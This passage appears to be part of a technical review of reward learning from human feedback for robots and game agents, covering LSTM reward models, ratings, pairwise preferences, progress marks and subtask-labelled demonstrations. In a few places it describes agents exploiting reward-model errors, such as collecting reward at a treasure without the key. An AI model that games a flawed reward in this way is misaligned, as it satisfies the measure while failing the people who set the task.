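In Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three LSTMs eventually learned the first subtask, landing and collecting the maximum of 49 for time on the pad. The second subtask was hovering, and only agents trained with the skip-connection LSTM learned to do it reliably. Their hovering return peaked at around 200. Agents trained with the other two LSTMs almost never earned any reward for hovering, even though one of these, the embedding-space LSTM, had predicted returns slightly better than the skip-connection LSTM.

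Surprisingly, an agent can do better with a learned reward than with the true one, even when the true reward is also the measure of success. The learned reward map for Lunar Lander may explain why. The true reward is the same everywhere in the hover zone, but the best skip-connection model gave more for the top half, where the lander has further to fall before it drops out of the zone. It also gave some reward on the way up from the pad and small penalties near the edges of the screen, where attempts end early. These are errors in predicting the true reward, but they guide the agent towards it. Early and colleagues also suggest that the learned hidden state may be easier for an agent to use than a raw count of steps.

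Better results than the oracle's are encouraging, but errors of this kind won't always help. Nothing in a reward model distinguishes errors that guide the agent from errors that mislead it, and the Key model had a misleading error.

### Checking what the hidden state records

Early and colleagues could plot the hidden state because it had only two numbers. For Key, the skip-connection LSTM placed attempts with the key and attempts without it in separate regions, and also separated them by horizontal position. For Lunar Lander, it separated attempts with fewer than 50 steps on the pad from those with more. The model had received only total scores, so it had learned the two subtask statuses without labels for them.

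The researchers coloured the plots with the true hidden state, which made the regions easy to identify. For a real display, someone would have to watch recordings from each region and decide what they had in common. That is still easier than defining a completed roll, because the person only has to recognise one.

They also wrote trajectories by hand to see how the hidden state changed. In one for the Key task, the agent goes to the treasure without the key and stays there until the end, for a true return of 0. The hidden state starts in the "no key" region but gradually drifts into the "key" region, where the model gives a reward. A robot could presumably exploit a similar error in assembly by holding the drill against an empty hole until the reward model counted the screw as inserted.

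Early and colleagues suspect that the data caused the drift. They had deliberately collected attempts that reached the treasure with the key, but none that reached it without the key, so long stays at the treasure nearly always went with having the key. They suggest adding a fourth group of attempts to correct this. That is sensible when someone knows that the key matters. But if the subtasks haven't been named, nobody knows which combinations are missing from the data, and such an error may not appear until an agent has found it.

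### Noisy scores

To imitate human mistakes, Early and colleagues swapped up to half of the oracle labels between trajectories and retrained the models for the four tasks in the square.

Predictions worsened as the share of swapped labels grew, but the skip-connection LSTM usually remained the most accurate. At least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before it did as badly as the memoryless model did on perfect labels. The one exception was the reward error for Timer, where noise had erratic effects.

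This is good evidence of robustness to random mistakes, which are equally likely to raise or lower a score and tend to cancel out over thousands of attempts. But if every judge misses a short pause between two manoeuvres, the model will learn that the pause doesn't matter, however many scores it receives. That counts as an error only if the judges would change their minds after seeing a replay.

### From exact returns to human ratings

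Early and colleagues say their labels differ from human ones in the form of the judgement, the number of labels and the amount of noise, but they tested only the effect of noise. The form matters because a score in the Key task is an exact count of the steps spent at the treasure with the key, and few people could watch a video of an attempt and tell whether it should score 37 or 36.

Sports judges calculate a gymnast's difficulty score by adding up values for separate elements. For folding a shirt, people would more naturally choose a category such as "bad", "fair" or "good". In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on ratings of this kind, both simulated and from people. Each person rates one attempt at a time, without having to compare it with another.

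Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, developed a way to learn from ratings without assigning a number of points to each category. Their method takes one attempt from each category, predicts the returns and ranks the attempts by these predictions. The loss is the mean squared difference between each attempt's rank and its rating, where 0 is the lowest. Suppose attempts rated 1, 2 and 0 have predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1. The model has put the "fair" attempt below the "bad" one, and the loss is

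$$\tfrac13\big[(0-1)^2+(2-2)^2+(1-0)^2\big]=\tfrac23$$

The method uses a smooth approximation of the ranks so that small changes in the predicted returns change the loss, which lets training reduce the loss.

Eight people tested the method on two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target and a single leg that hops. Each person gave 100 ratings per robot and chose how many categories to use, which ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to attempts with similar true returns, but agents trained on human ratings still did almost as well as agents trained on simulated ones. The participants found the work easy, rating the overall workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

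These results make it more plausible that people could supply the scores that Early and colleagues' models need, but they don't show whether a model can infer subtask status from those scores. Kharyal and colleagues' reward depends only on the current state and action. Their theory also assumes that the model can represent the person's true reward, which would be false if the model had no memory and the person cared about order. The loss needs only predicted returns, so it could also be used to train an LSTM.

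The participants rated segments of trajectories, which is reasonable if the value of each moment doesn't depend on what came before. But in the Key task, a segment that begins after the agent has collected the key looks the same as one in which it never collected it, so the person rating it can't know whether the treasure should count. An LSTM that started each segment from $h'_0$ would have the same problem. People would have to watch complete attempts, which takes longer, or the program would have to show them what happened before the segment began.

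A hundred ratings may also be too few. The experiments in the square used 50 times as many labels, and each label was more informative than a category. Early and colleagues did not report how the error changes with the number of labels, so we don't know how many attempts a person would need to score.

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) has people assign a category to each complete attempt and allows the reward to depend on the entire trajectory. It argues that categories are easier for people to give than real numbers and more informative than a yes or no. The method learns how much weight to give to features of a trajectory, so its success with ordered subtasks would depend on whether those features captured the order.

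### Other ways to divide a score

Researchers have also studied how to divide a score without human judges, in environments that give a reward only at the end of an attempt. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a transformer to predict the return, then calculates a reward for each step from the transformer's attention values, which control how much each step contributes to the prediction. The method doesn't require the rewards to add up to the return, even approximately. This avoids a constraint that Early and colleagues impose, but it means nobody can check the rewards by comparing their sum with the score.

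*Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) predicts a probability distribution for the reward at each step and accounts for dependencies between steps. If the uncertainty is held fixed, its training objective reduces to the usual squared error. Agents trained this way learned faster and performed better on MuJoCo benchmarks, which use simulated robots. For ambiguous subtasks, the uncertainty estimates might help a person choose which attempts to score next.

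Neither method was designed to give the agent a record of its subtask status, which Early and colleagues found essential. An agent that received only the divided rewards would still have no record of whether it had the key.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists Early and colleagues among a few researchers who have dropped the assumption of a Markovian reward. The others include DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, whose reward model has a memory, and the developers of Preference Transformer, which learns from comparisons between trajectories. No later test of Early and colleagues' method with human judges or camera images has been found, although one may exist. Early and colleagues proposed both as future work in 2022. They also proposed alternating between training the agent and collecting new scores, so that judges could give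 lower scores to an agent that had settled at the treasure without a key.

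## Learning from comparisons between trajectories and between moments

People who would struggle to score a flying display could still say which of two displays they preferred. A judge has to apply the same scale to hundreds of attempts to score them consistently, but needs no scale to compare two. Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and suffer less from bias and inconsistency.

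The drawback of comparisons is that each answer contains little information. Choosing one of two attempts supplies at most one bit, while a score with 100 possible values could supply up to 6.6 bits. With so little information, a reward model can easily learn to reward an irrelevant detail that happened to be more common in the preferred attempts.

### Turning choices into rewards

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each option a score and predicts choices from the difference between the scores. For trajectories, the score is the predicted return, $\hat G$. The probability that a person prefers trajectory $\xi_1$ to trajectory $\xi_2$ is

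$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\frac{e^{\hat G_1}}{e^{\hat G_1}+e^{\hat G_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat G_1-\hat G_2)}}$$

Suppose the model predicts a return of 3 for one roll and 2 for another. The difference is 1, so the model gives a 73% chance that the judge will choose the first roll. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. If the judge prefers the first roll, the loss is $-\ln 0.73\approx0.31$. If the judge prefers the second, the loss is $-\ln 0.27\approx1.31$, and training raises the reward for every step of the second roll and lowers it for every step of the first. The gradient on each step's reward has size 0.73 when the judge prefers the second roll and 0.27 when the judge prefers the first, so choices to which the model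 gave a lower probability change the rewards more.

Adding 1 to the reward for every step would leave all these probabilities unchanged, provided the two trajectories were equally long. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether either attempt at a subtask succeeded. A person can prefer one of two badly folded shirts, and the model will learn that this shirt is better without learning that neither is folded properly. If a robot has to move on to the next subtask once the current one is complete, someone must still choose what predicted return counts as complete.

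A reward model learned from comparisons still needs a memory. A Markovian model can't distinguish a roll followed by a loop from the reverse, so it predicts a 50% chance that each is preferred, with a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, even if the judge always prefers the roll first.

### The simulated backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this approach up to neural networks and used it to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the backflip that Early and colleagues later wanted to extend. While Hopper practised, a program picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from its attempts, and a person chose the better clip, called the two equal or said they couldn't be compared. The reward model kept learning from the answers, and the robot kept training on the latest version of the reward.

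The program trained several reward models and had people compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. Its predictions included a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice between 5% and 95%. One careless answer about two very different clips could otherwise have a huge loss, but these bounds keep the loss from any answer to at most $-\ln 0.05\approx3$.

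The simulated robot Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. In other experiments they hired contractors, who took three to five seconds per comparison on average. After 700 comparisons, robots in eight standard simulated tasks did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, although each experiment with real people was run only once.

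Christiano and colleagues report, from experience, not measurement, that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They used oracle labels to measure how well a reward model learns from each kind of label. Comparisons worked much better than scores in the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied a lot in size, which made the scores hard to predict. In Atari games, where the program reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

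Longer clips gave more information per question but less per second of video. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which answer time grew in proportion to clip length.

A clip of one or two seconds can show a backflip but not a roll and a loop, so an order of manoeuvres would never have appeared in the data. The robots' reward models couldn't have represented an order anyway, because their only inputs were the current observation and action. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest using a recurrent network when the reward depends on everything the agent has observed.

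### Acrobatic flight

Merk and colleagues have since used comparisons for aerobatics, training a small drone in simulation to fly powerloops (vertical loops flown one after another). Each training run used 1,000 comparisons between 1.25-second clips.

Their reward model is a group of five neural networks. Each one predicts a reward for the current step, and the average of the five serves as the estimate. The spread between them indicates how uncertain that estimate is. For a whole clip, the method adds up the averages to get a mean return, $\mu$, and adds up the squared spreads to get a variance, $\sigma^2$. The chance that a person prefers the first clip is then

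$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two means are 3 and 2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 92%. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to 64%. The Bradley–Terry model would give 73% in both cases.

Adding up the squared spreads assumes that the errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful for the same reason that repeated digging misled Li and colleagues' robot. Consecutive steps of a flight look alike, so a network that overrates one will probably overrate the next. For a 60-step clip with the same spread at each step, the total standard deviation is about 7.7 times the spread at one step if the errors are independent, but 60 times if they are perfectly correlated.

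The drone also earns a bonus for doing things on which the five networks disagree, which encourages it to explore where further human answers would be most useful. Before each round of retraining, the program tests the networks on the newest answers and restarts the worst one from random weights, which helps keep the five from becoming too similar.

Merk and colleagues compared this method with a standard one, Preference PPO, using oracle labels computed from a hand-written reward. Drones trained directly on that reward scored 432 on average (SD 191). The new method reached 88.4% of that score, at 382 (SD 81), and Preference PPO reached 55.2%, at 239 (SD 158). Each average covers only three runs, and the standard deviations are large.

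It is also hard to say which part of the method helped. Modelling the uncertainty raised the standard method's score from 239 to 281, adding the exploration bonus lowered it to 154, and restarting the worst network raised it to 382. Each variant was run three times, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

The labels and the final score both came from the hand-written reward, so the 88.4% measures how much of a known formula the method could recover from 1,000 choices, not how much people liked the flying. For that, Merk and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which one person gave 1,000 labels, which took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training time.

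This experiment produced the 60.7% agreement between the hand-written reward and human choices, excluding ties. The person who labelled the clips had also designed the reward, so ignorance of the task can't explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues attribute it to qualities the formula didn't capture, such as smoothness and timing. Some of it may also come from inconsistent labelling, but nobody measured how often the same person would repeat a choice when shown the same two clips again.

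They then flew the trained policies on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The policies trained on the hand-written reward, on oracle labels with each method and on the human labels all managed continuous powerloops, so this test doesn't show which method is better. A second manoeuvre, a vertical figure of eight, is more impressive. The drone learned it from human comparisons, with no hand-written reward and no change to the training settings, and then flew it in the real world.

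### Why the drone did without a memory

The drone's reward model was Markovian, meaning it had no memory and used only the current observation and action. The observation included the drone's position, velocity, orientation, rate of rotation and previous command. Merk and colleagues say that observers judge a manoeuvre as a whole, in ways that are hard to express in Markovian terms, yet this reward was good enough to teach both manoeuvres.

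The likely reason is that neither manoeuvre requires the drone to remember what it has done. At every point on a loop there is one right direction to fly, so a reward for moving that way will keep the drone going round. The hand-written reward did this by rewarding speed along a circle, and it also penalised jerky commands and leaving the plane of the circle. The figure of eight is slightly harder because the drone passes through the crossing twice on each lap, but it flies in a different direction each time, so its velocity shows which half comes next.

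Both manoeuvres also repeat indefinitely, so the reward model never had to detect that one was complete. But in a display of two loops followed by a roll, the drone could be in the same place at the same speed after each loop, so the reward model would need a count of the loops to determine whether another should follow. Clips of 1.25 seconds would probably be too short for a person to see the difference. Merk and colleagues' results therefore provide good evidence that people can teach the shape and style of a manoeuvre by comparing clips, but little about how to teach a sequence.

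### Adding history and importance weights

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the reward model so that it could use the history of a clip. They replaced the predicted return in the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum over the clip's $H$ steps:

$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on every step from the start of the clip up to $t$, so the reward for a loop can be higher after a roll than before one. The importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, including what happens after $t$. Setting every weight to 1 and ignoring the history would reduce this to the usual model.

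A transformer first summarises the clip up to each step, and the rewards come from these summaries. A second layer compares each step with all the others, earlier and later, and produces the weights, which add up to 1.

Kim and colleagues introduced the weights because people are very sensitive to remarkable moments. Suppose a robot walks well for 99 steps, earning 0.1 for each, and falls on one step, earning −5. The plain sum is 4.9, so the usual model predicts that people will almost certainly prefer this clip to one of the robot standing still and earning 0. If the fall has half the total weight, the weighted sum is $0.5\times(-5)+0.5\times0.1=-2.45$, and the model predicts that 92% will prefer the clip of the robot standing still. The usual model could predict the same preference if the fall had a reward of −20 instead of −5, but it couldn't make the same fall matter more in one clip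 than in another.

The agent trains on $\hat r_t$ alone, without the weights, so it optimises a different quantity from the one the model fitted to people's choices. In the example, the robot that falls would still earn 4.9.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on simulated robots, making 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task themselves. Each clip lasted three seconds. As baselines, they trained a memoryless model and the skip-connection LSTM of Early and colleagues on the same answers. The table gives average scores on the original tasks, where higher is better.

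| Tasks | Original task reward | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze on four legs | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Moving objects with an arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer had the best average of the three learned models on each group of tasks. In the mazes, the LSTM did only slightly better than the model with no memory, and with the arm it did worse. This tests Early and colleagues' network on real human judgements, but not their whole method, because the people compared short clips instead of scoring complete attempts and the agents did not receive the hidden state.

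Preference Transformer also did much better than the memoryless model in the mazes when the labels came from the original task reward, which is Markovian, scoring 50.0 compared with 26.3. Its advantage with human labels is therefore not enough to show that people's judgements depended on history. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history helped the transformer produce a reward that was easier to learn from.

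The hopping and walking tasks provide better evidence that human judgements differ from oracle labels. The memoryless model's average score fell from 79.6 with oracle labels to 62.4 with human ones, while Preference Transformer's rose from 80.1 to 83.7. However, most of the fall came from one hopping dataset, where results varied greatly between runs.

The importance weights may help people find subtasks. In two example maze clips from Kim and colleagues, the weight rises sharply when the robot turns towards the goal and when it flips on to its back. Someone looking for where the steps of a task begin and end could start with such moments, but two clips are too few to show how often the peaks would be in the right places.

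The reward model's memory is also short, covering only the last 100 steps, or three seconds. That is long enough for a somersault, but when a robot builds the model aeroplane, the reward may depend on whether it tightened a screw five minutes ago. The LSTM hidden state in Early and colleagues' model has no fixed limit, although it can still lose information over a long attempt.

### The double backflip

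Kim and colleagues also used 300 comparisons to teach Hopper to do a double backflip. A robot trained with a memoryless reward failed to learn this. They explain that the reward has to account for the number of rotations, which the current state doesn't show. A single backflip doesn't require this, since the current state shows whether the robot is spinning backwards in the air or standing upright on the ground.

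A later experiment makes this explanation less certain. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) taught Hopper a double backflip from 1,032 preferences. They describe their reward models as small two-layer networks and don't mention a memory. The robot may not need to count turns, because if it is rewarded more for jumping higher and spinning faster, it could eventually have enough time and speed for two. It would need to count if it had to do exactly two turns when it could manage three. The memoryless reward in Kim and colleagues' experiment may also have failed for lack of data.

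Kompatscher and colleagues collected their preferences in 34 minutes, or about one every two seconds, by letting people compare groups of clips. The program arranges all the clips on screen by similarity, and the person picks two groups and says which is closer to the intended behaviour. The program then samples pairs of clips from the two groups, taking as many pairs as there are clips in the larger one. One comparison between a group of eight and a group of five therefore yields eight preferences.

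For an ambiguous subtask, grouping clips could quickly separate attempts that reached a certain step from attempts that didn't. A person could put all the clips showing a finished roll in one group without saying what they had in common. Because every pair inherits the judgement of its group, a clip in the wrong group produces wrong labels for pairs that nobody checked individually.

### Comparing moments in one attempt

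Comparing two attempts works well when both are at the same task. A five-minute session in which a helper brings someone a cup and answers questions about the furniture is much harder to compare with two minutes of tidying toys. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a team at DeepMind avoided this problem by comparing moments within a single session.

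The sessions took place in the Playhouse, a simulated house where one player gives instructions and another carries them out. In most of the sessions that mattered for training, a person gave instructions and an agent tried to follow them. Raters later watched recordings from the agent's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or regress. They could move back and forth through the video and chose which moments to mark.

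The instructions to raters used the example of putting an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom. A rater could give separate positive marks when the agent picked up the duck, entered the bedroom and put the duck on the shelf. Negative marks were for clear mistakes and irrelevant actions, such as picking up something else or wandering into the wrong room. These positive marks fall at the ends of subtasks, although nobody had to list the subtasks in advance or define when each was complete.

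The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The marks train a neural network to estimate a utility, $U(x_{\le t})$, from everything the agent has seen and heard up to time $t$. For an earlier time $t_1$ and a later time $t_2$ with only positive marks between them, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(U(x_{\le t_2})-U(x_{\le t_1})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

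This is the Bradley–Terry formula with two moments in place of two trajectories. If all the marks between the two moments are negative, the utilities swap places. If there are no marks between them, the training penalises any change in utility. The training ignores pairs with both positive and negative marks between them, because the marks don't show whether the situation became better or worse overall.

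Suppose the agent picks up the duck after 20 seconds, drops it at 35, picks it up again at 40 and puts it on the shelf at 60. The rater marks the drop as negative and the other three events as positive. Training can use the pair of moments at 10 and 30 seconds, where the later one is better, and the pair at 30 and 37 seconds, where the earlier one is better. It ignores the pair at 10 and 50 seconds.

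The agent's reward is the change in utility from one step to the next:

$$r_t=U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)$$

If the utility in the example goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, then to 1 and then to 2, the rewards are 1, −1, 1 and 1, for a total of 2. An agent that never dropped the duck would also get 2. A reward of 1 for each positive mark, with no deduction for the drop, would have given the agent that dropped the duck 3 and encouraged it to keep dropping it. The subtraction prevents this as long as each drop lowers the utility as much as picking the duck up raises it. Training encourages that but doesn't guarantee it, because the utility depends on the whole history and could gradually increase.

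Early and colleagues' embedding-space LSTM also computed rewards as differences between successive predictions, and in some tasks those rewards were badly wrong. The marks should help prevent this, because 14 marks spread over five minutes test the utility at many points instead of only at the end.

The utility network includes an LSTM, so it can keep track of which steps are complete. The agent has its own LSTM with the same basic design, so it can learn to remember what it has done. It does not need the reward model's hidden state, which agents received in the experiments by Early and colleagues.

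The team also trained a network to predict the marks directly, estimating at each step whether a rater would give a positive mark, a negative mark or none. Agents trained this way did better than agents that only imitated people, but significantly worse than agents trained on the utility. One possible reason is that raters don't click at exactly the right instant. A network that predicts marks has to learn when people click, whereas the utility is learned from comparisons between pairs of moments, and a click that comes half a second late still falls between most of the same pairs.

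### How the agents did with people

The agents first learned by imitating people, then combined this with reinforcement learning on the new reward. In the final test, people gave them live instructions for five minutes at a time and judged whether each interaction succeeded. The agents succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than agents trained by imitation alone. The paper describes this as both 92% and 93% of the rate for human players in the same role, so the human rate must have been about 96% or 97%.

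The team also trained agents with hard-coded checks for six kinds of instruction, such as putting one named object next to another. These agents did well on the same kinds of instruction when the same checks scored them, but poorly when people judged them on 162 scenarios from real sessions. The researchers suggest that the agents couldn't cope with the variety of people's requests. The result is therefore better evidence that the six tasks were too narrow than that the checks were faulty. Still, to avoid the problem, an engineer would have to write a check for every kind of request.

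The team repeated the whole process for one type of request, building a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent and trained a new agent on people's marks, then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and trained again. After the second round, the agent scored higher than human players on a test of tower building. Building a tower is a good example of an ordered task, since the first block must be placed before the second, but the team didn't report how well the utility tracked the individual steps.

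The main obstacle to copying this is the amount of labelling. At five minutes each, 364,690 episodes come to about 30,000 hours of video, while the backflip needed less than an hour of someone's time. The comparison is a little unfair because the Playhouse agents learned to follow a huge variety of instructions, but even the tower, a single type of task, used 121,000 episodes.

Kaufmann and colleagues classify these marks alongside reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve of the reward with a mouse. The curve gives a value for every time step and can show that one improvement matters more than another. Marking an improvement takes only a single click but treats all improvements as equal, so placing the duck on the shelf counts the same as entering the bedroom unless the model learns a difference from other pairs.

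The DeepMind team warn that raters may focus on what has just happened and miss its longer-term consequences. An agent might then avoid an action that raters usually mark as negative, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, if a robot has folded a shirt over a pleat, it should unfold the shirt next, but a rater may well mark that as regress. The agent would lose reward immediately and could recover it only by completing a better fold several steps later. The interface allowed raters to watch to the end and then go back and mark the unfolding as progress, but this takes longer than marking the video as it plays.

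## Naming the subtasks in advance and labelling their boundaries

A person can watch a recording and mark the frame where flattening a shirt ends, even if they can't say what makes the shirt flat enough. If an engineer lists the subtasks first, annotators can divide every recording into the same named steps and mark the first and last frame of each. These labels provide the information that a reward machine needs from its labelling function. People label a few hundred recordings, and a model learns to predict the labels for new ones.

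Labelling the boundaries may be easier than it sounds, because most of the recordings show people demonstrating the task. A demonstrator stops flattening and starts folding once the shirt looks flat enough, so the annotator can often just mark where the movements change. The label then depends as much on the demonstrator's judgement of the shirt as on the annotator's. This shortcut is less reliable for a robot's own attempts, because a robot may start folding a shirt that is still crumpled.

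In the Playhouse, a rater's mark didn't show which step the agent had finished. With a fixed list of subtasks, a model can learn to predict which subtask is under way as well as whether the agent is making progress.

### Using the subtask number as the reward

Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, present a reward model called REDS that treats the labels themselves as the reward. Each frame's target is the number of the current subtask, which goes up by one whenever the demonstrator finishes a step. Training makes the model's output correlate with that number by minimising the distance

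$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. On new recordings of a furniture task, the distance was 0.07, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99.

A reward that changes only at the boundaries gives a robot no guidance in the middle of a long subtask. REDS therefore adds a penalty during training when a later frame of a demonstration doesn't score at least a set margin higher than an earlier one. There are no subtask labels while the robot practises, so the model identifies the current subtask by finding the written description that best matches the latest camera images.

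In the hardest test, a real robot had to pick up a furniture leg, insert it and screw it in. After learning from 300 demonstrations, the robot completed an average of 1.10 subtasks per attempt, and 150 practice attempts with REDS as the reward raised this to 2.45. A rival method, DrS, raised the average only from 1.05 to 1.10, even though a person identified the subtasks for it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know the subtasks in advance, and that REDS has difficulty detecting small changes such as the leg being screwed in.

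### Progress labels from average shares

For SARM, which estimates progress continuously, Chen and colleagues wrote two lists of subtasks for folding a T-shirt. The shorter list has five: grab the shirt, move it to the centre, flatten it, fold it and put it in the corner. The longer one has eight, mainly because it splits the folding into four folds and a rotation. Annotators watched the view from above and recorded the first and last frame of each subtask, using the short list for 500 demonstrations and the long list for another 200. The researchers discarded demonstrations with a missing step or a serious mistake, such as an arm hitting the table hard.

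The next step turns these boundaries into a progress value for every frame. If demonstration $i$ lasts $T_i$ frames and spends $L_{i,k}$ of them on subtask $k$, the average share of that subtask over $M$ demonstrations is

$$\bar\alpha_k=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{L_{i,k}}{T_i}$$

A frame $t$ in subtask $k$, which runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$, then gets the label

$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

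where $P_{k-1}$ is the sum of the average shares of all earlier subtasks. Every demonstration therefore has the same progress value at the same boundary, however long it took to get there.

Suppose the task has three subtasks and two demonstrations. In the first, the shirt comes out of the box nearly flat. In the second, the demonstrator struggles with the shirt for more than two and a half minutes.

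| Subtask | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten | 20 s (20%) | 160 s (80%) | 50% |
| Fold | 60 s (60%) | 30 s (15%) | 37.5% |
| Put away | 20 s (20%) | 10 s (5%) | 12.5% |

If the label were the fraction of the recording that had elapsed, the flattened shirt would get 0.2 in the first demonstration and 0.8 in the second. Labelling by elapsed time gave the same flat shirt values anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 in Chen and colleagues' data. A model trained on such labels is given nearly identical pictures with very different targets, and can at best predict a value in between. With average shares, the flattened shirt gets 0.5 in both demonstrations. Halfway through folding, the label is $0.5+0.375\times0.5\approx0.69$ in both, compared with 0.5 and 0.875 under elapsed time.

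On the short list, the real shares were 25% for flattening and 55% for folding. With the time for grabbing and moving the shirt included, flattening ends at 35%. It also ends at 35% on the long list, which annotators used on different demonstrations, so dividing the folding more finely did not change the value of a flat shirt.

Elapsed time still determines the labels inside each subtask. After 80 seconds of the second demonstration, half the flattening time has passed and the label is 0.25, even if the shirt is as crumpled as it was at the start. The resulting error can't exceed the subtask's share of the task. But such errors are most likely during flattening, which is also the subtask whose progress people find hardest to define.

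### Estimating the subtask and the progress within it

SARM uses two neural networks of the same basic design. The subtask estimator gives a probability for each subtask on the list, and SARM picks the most likely one. The within-subtask estimator receives that choice and predicts how much of the subtask is complete, from 0 to 1. SARM then combines the chosen subtask and the predicted completion using the formula for $y_t$, with the predicted completion replacing the fraction of time elapsed. For example, if SARM picks the folding subtask of the three-step task and predicts that it is 40% complete, the predicted progress is $0.5+0.375\times0.4=0.65$.

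Both networks receive the first camera image of the recording and eight more, spaced one second apart, so apart from the first image they cover only about eight seconds. This is enough for a shirt, because its current shape shows most of what has happened to it. It wouldn't be enough for an aerobatic display in which the roll ended ten seconds before the loop, because the images would no longer include the roll.

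Since the researchers removed the demonstrations with mistakes, the training data would normally contain no examples of lost progress. They therefore sometimes add a few earlier frames to the end of a sequence in reverse order, so the shirt appears to unfold itself, and the progress label falls to match. This technique comes from ReWiND, an earlier reward model that learns from elapsed-time labels. It is a simple way to provide examples of lost progress, but real failures don't always look like a demonstration running backwards, since a dropped screw, for example, falls to the table instead of travelling back along the robot's path.

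### How the reward models did on real attempts

Chen and colleagues collected 36 attempts by a real robot to fold a T-shirt, of which 12 were successful, 12 partly successful and 12 failed. They tried to recover these categories from each model's progress estimates. They counted an attempt as a predicted success if its final progress was above 0.8 and its average over the last third was above 0.6. They divided the remaining attempts into partial successes and failures according to their average progress.

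They compared SARM with several other reward models, including GVL, which uses a pretrained vision-language model to estimate the progress shown in shuffled frames, and VLC, which learns to give later frames higher scores. The table shows how many attempts of each kind each model classified correctly and its mean squared error on new human demonstrations.

| Reward model | Successes (of 12) | Partial successes (of 12) | Failures (of 12) | Error on demonstrations |
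|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 | 0.009 |
| SARM without reversed frames | 12 | 9 | 9 | 0.008 |
| ReWiND | 12 | 8 | 7 | 0.019 |
| REDS | 12 | 8 | 7 | 0.036 |
| VLC | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| GVL | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0.064 |

SARM got 35 of the 36 right. Removing the reversed frames made almost no difference to the error on demonstrations but caused five more mistakes on the robot's attempts. Accuracy on demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can recognise failure, since a model can do well on them by assuming things always improve. The paper gives REDS an overall score of 0.16, but this breakdown works out at 0.50, the same as ReWiND.

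In one failed attempt, the robot flattened the shirt and nearly finished folding it, then crumpled it and put it in the corner. SARM's estimate fell when the robot crumpled the shirt. ReWiND gave the ending a high score, probably because most recordings that end with a shirt in the corner are successful.

The advantage was smaller for unloading dishes from a rack, where SARM classified 30 attempts correctly and ReWiND 28. Both tests also use fixed cut-offs for success, so a model whose estimates rise in the right places but stop at 0.75 would not classify any attempt as successful.

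### Using predicted progress to choose what to imitate

The T-shirt policies learned to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, a method called behaviour cloning. Ordinary behaviour cloning gives every action equal weight, including those where the demonstrator fumbled. Chen and colleagues instead split the recordings into pieces of 25 actions, each a little under a second long, and weighted each piece by how much SARM's progress estimate rose during it.

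A piece in which progress falls gets a weight of 0, so the policy doesn't copy it. A piece in which progress rises by more than 0.01 gets the full weight of 1. At that pace, the whole task would take about a minute and a half, which is faster than about 95% of the demonstrations. Between these limits, the weight increases with the size of the rise, and a piece with average progress gets 0.5.

They trained four policies and tested each one 12 times from a flat shirt and 12 times from a crumpled one:

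| Training method | Starting flat | Starting crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning, all 200 hours | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Ordinary cloning, demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Weighted by ReWiND, all 200 hours | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Weighted by SARM, all 200 hours | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

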